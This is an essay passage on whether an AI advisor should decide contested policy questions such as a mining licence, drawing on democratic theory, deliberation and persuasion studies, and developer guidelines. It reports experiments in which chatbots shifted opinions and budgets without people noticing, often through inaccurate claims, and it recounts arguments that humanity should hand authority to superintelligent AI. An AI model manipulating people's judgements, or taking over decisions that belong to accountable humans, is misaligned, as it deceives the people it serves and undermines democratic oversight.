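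In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang rejects a rule that technology may only aid human decisions, because no government could enforce it worldwide and because algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage. That is a reason to make such systems safer, but not a reason for a ministry to adopt one, since a ministry can easily decline to automate its own licensing decisions even if it can't stop every bank from automating its loans.

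Parliament could also fix a carbon price of $120 a tonne and give an AI system the narrower task of applying it to every application. On the figures used so far, the system would license the small mine, but parliament would have made the judgement about carbon. Telling the system to "choose a reasonable carbon price" would hand it that judgement, because different reasonable prices could lead to any of the three options.

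### Authority over people who disagree

The philosopher David Estlund has a reply to anyone who claims power because they know the right answer: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" This objection would apply to the advisor even if it did know the right answer, and the argument from democratic legitimacy explains why.

1. A mining licence binds people who disagree about what matters.
2. Being right is not enough to entitle anyone to bind them.
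3. A decision-maker is entitled to bind them if they had an equal say in choosing it, or in choosing whoever appointed it.
4. Nobody has chosen the AI advisor in this way.

Therefore the advisor may not decide. It may still advise, since advice binds no one.

Critics can point out that unelected experts already decide a great deal. Since 1997 a committee at the Bank of England has set interest rates, which can move large sums between savers and borrowers. In the United States, Congress told the EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". If particles do harm at every level, as expert panels have found, the EPA can't determine from science alone which level is low enough. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the arrangement in 2001 and agreed that the agency may not consider costs when it sets the standards.

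This reply answers the claim that nobody has chosen the advisor, because parliament could choose it. The argument therefore shows only that an AI system would need authorisation. The remaining question is how much power a parliament may hand over. John Locke wrote that a legislature's power was "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", which would rule out giving anyone an open-ended power to set the country's priorities. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed a more usable test in *Unelected Power* (2018). Under it, legislators should delegate only when they can state a clear objective and the public can monitor whether the experts are meeting it, and they should keep big choices about distribution and values.

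Interest rates fit that test fairly well because anyone can compare inflation with the target, but the mine fits it badly. Twenty years later, the public could find out how many birds had survived and how much ore the company had sold, but no statistic would show whether $120 had been the right price for a tonne of CO2.

Albania has gone further than most countries in handing government decisions to AI. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up, so a person still answered for it. Tenders are also an easier case than mines, because a government can state in advance that it wants the cheapest bid that meets the specification.

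A central banker is the same person from one hearing to the next, but a company can change an AI delegate's instructions between two licence decisions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, between September 2025 and August 2026. Most had nothing to do with questions like the mine, but if one did, two similar mines could get different answers without any vote or change of minister. A ministry could limit the problem by keeping to one version of a model, publishing the instructions it gives the model, and letting applicants appeal to a person.

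The people who shape a model's judgements are also few. Wang objects to training AI on the judgements of a small expert elite, because such a group would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy. The same objection applies to a company's employees, unless a parliament has knowingly approved what they wrote.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI system could help people make a judgement without making it for them. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this and reported the results in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate laws come out of free discussion.

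People in Britain, in groups of about five, each wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked a winner from those predictions. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it in response.

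The experiments involved 5,734 people. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as if four people in 100 had changed sides on an evenly divided question. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the population.

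The 56 per cent is a modest win over amateurs. The human mediators were other participants, who could earn a bonus for writing well. The system also didn't check facts or keep the discussion on the subject. A statement can also win approval by being vague. "The region needs jobs, and its marshes deserve protection" might please all five members of a group without helping the ministry decide which mine to license. A ministry that used the system would have to ask a definite question, such as what minimum income per hectare would justify building.

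Andrew Konya and colleagues tried related methods outside the laboratory. Between April and July 2024 they used language models and online dialogues with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who produced joint statements that at least 84 per cent of each side supported. That is impressive during a war, though people who already work for peace are a favourable group for such an exercise.

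In both projects people supplied the opinions and approved the result, which avoids most objections about legitimacy. The software still has some influence, because its designer chooses the voting rule that picks between drafts, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule as much as to the three ministers' votes. Even so, the software could make a citizens' assembly on a quarry affordable, which would be a bigger gain than a slightly better estimate of what a hectare is worth.

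### How conversation with AI moves opinions

An AI advisor can influence a decision even when someone else makes it. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who had discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model did, and about two-fifths of the change remained a month later.

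Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Among people who initially disagreed, the most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinion by about 26 points on a 100-point scale. It worked mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, about 30 per cent of which were inaccurate.

AI models have a smaller but still noticeable effect on voters in elections. In a *Nature* paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by closer to 10 points.

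The researchers in those experiments told the models to persuade, which a ministry wouldn't do. A 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues is closer to the minister's situation. They gave 299 Americans, roughly half Republicans and half Democrats, a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing spare money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After a few messages, the participants' budgets had moved towards the chatbot's slant, whichever party they supported. Dividing a budget means setting weights, so a slanted advisor could presumably also change how much weight a minister gives a wetland.

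People may not notice that an AI's advice has influenced their moral judgement. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed participants advice from ChatGPT, which had argued on different occasions both for and against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants leaned towards whichever answer they had read, but 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

These figures probably overstate the effect on a real licence, because a minister also hears objections from civil servants, newspapers and angry constituents. But lobbyists usually argue for different outcomes. If most ministries consulted the same model, its slant would bias all of them in the same direction, with no rival adviser to reveal it.

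### What developers ask of their models

AI developers' published guidelines on contested values mostly favour restraint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) considers whether a clever enough model could work out the right behaviour for itself, and answers that in ethics "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". It also explains why OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If the models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality" on a very large scale.

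Objectivity is therefore a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. A ministry could tell the model to assume a carbon price of $120, and anyone who read the instruction would know where the figure came from. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* quotes the Model Spec's statement that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", even if that means staying neutral on things some people consider morally wrong.

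Two examples in the October 2025 version clarify what this means (OpenAI, 2025). In one, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, and in the approved reply the assistant starts by saying that only the user can decide. In the other, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. The assistant declines to give direct advice but offers to make the case for and against, and OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a mistake. The company revised the document again in August 2026, adding a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

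Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. This reticence applies only where people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. When the evidence is clear, the constitution tells Claude to say so plainly. By that standard, Claude should tell a minister that the badly sited mine is the worse of the two small ones, but shouldn't volunteer an opinion on what a hectare is worth.

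Deciding which questions count as contested is a value judgement. Few people want a model to be neutral about slavery, so a company has to decide which questions its model should be neutral about. The guidelines also describe intended behaviour, which a model may not match. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A ministry should therefore test how a model answers questions about mines before relying on what its developer has promised.

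### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026, a report by Axios started a public argument among the heads of the main AI companies about whether people should hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that many people inside Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any person. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their favourite comparison is with self-driving cars. They say people should drive less if the statistics show that these cars are safer.

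Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

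Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on such tasks was mixed. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he likened the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

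Amodei's rivals had already publicly supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed competitors of repeating such slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass people, with safeguards before each step up.

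All of these companies sell systems that take over more and more work, so their statements are partly advertising. They are closer on the principle than the headlines suggested, since Altman and Amodei both reject handing government over to AI. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, described a different danger in a lecture at Harvard. He thinks the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will come to run society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

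Self-driving cars are a good argument for letting an AI decide when people agree on the measure of success, such as fewer injuries per mile. The example gives only weak support for letting an AI decide about the mine, because people disagree about what to count as success there. Statistics could show that an AI predicts the birds' survival or the price of ore better than any official, but not that it is better at choosing between the birds and the ore.

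Amodei's line between governing and doing a task is harder to draw than it sounds. Processing a licence application from start to finish looks like a task, but it requires the system to put a price on carbon, which is governing. A ministry that automated its licensing one step at a time might therefore hand over the value judgement to the system without anyone having decided to.

### An answer for the minister

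Suppose the minister asks an AI advisor which mine to license. A good answer might read as follows.

> You can drop the badly sited mine, because it costs and earns the same as the other small mine but emits 0.1 million tonnes more CO2 a year and destroys 200 more hectares of wetland. If it would bring work to a place that needs it more, that could be a reason to put it back. The best of the other three options depends on how much you think it is worth paying to avoid a tonne of CO2. The full mine is best below about $70, the small mine between about $70 and $172, and no mine above $172. US government estimates published since 2021 include $51, $120 and $190, and much of the difference comes from how heavily they discount harm to people in the future. These thresholds use a discount rate of 3 per cent, count a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, and value the wetland at what a million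 households say they would pay to keep it. If that value rises by 2 per cent a year as incomes grow, the full mine is never the best option, and the small mine is best only up to $118. More data about the mine can't settle how much income people here should give up to spare others from warming and to keep the wetland. I can set out the strongest case for each option, or tell you which one follows from a price you choose.

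An advisor in a hurry would be most likely to cut the third paragraph, and cutting it would do the most harm. The minister would then think that only the carbon price depended on a judgement, when the wetland's value and the discount rate do too.

Many ministers would find this answer irritating. They pay human consultants for recommendations, and an advisor that never makes one can seem to be protecting itself. A neutral answer can also influence the decision. If the advisor had listed only the estimates of $76 and $120, it would in effect have recommended the small mine. A minister can argue with an open recommendation more easily than with a slanted list.

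A recommendation can be mistaken for more calculation. For example, an advisor might suggest the option that the minister would regret least, whichever carbon price turned out to be right. Regret here means the net benefit lost by not choosing the best option at that price.

| Carbon prices considered | Largest regret, full mine (million dollars) | Largest regret, small mine (million dollars) | Largest regret, no mine (million dollars) | Least regret |
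|---|---|---|---|---|
| $51, $120, $190 | 1,030 | 139 | 1,038 | Small mine |
| $120, $190, $340 | 3,262 | 1,252 | 385 | No mine |

If the options are judged by their worst regret, the small mine looks like the safe compromise on the first set of prices, since it is never more than 139 million dollars behind the best option. On the second set, which contains the EPA's 2023 estimates, the same rule favours building no mine. The advisor would have chosen both the prices and the rule. A minister told only that "the small mine minimises regret" would not know that the advisor had made either choice.

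By default, then, the advisor should, like the model answer, give a recommendation for each carbon price and none overall. It can still help the minister choose a price. If the minister names $100, the advisor can reply that this favours the small mine, and point out that last year the ministry refused a project that would have passed at that price. It can also make the best case against whatever the minister is leaning towards. This way the minister gives a view before the advisor responds to it, which matters because the participants in Krügel's experiment couldn't tell how much the advice had influenced them.

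If the minister then asks what the advisor would do, refusing to answer is unhelpful. The advisor can say that it would license the small mine and that this means accepting a carbon price between $70 and $172, and explain why a reasonable person might reject that. Even if the minister agrees, the published decision should present the price as the minister's own and give the minister's reasons, so that people who lose the marsh or the jobs know whom to argue with and vote against.
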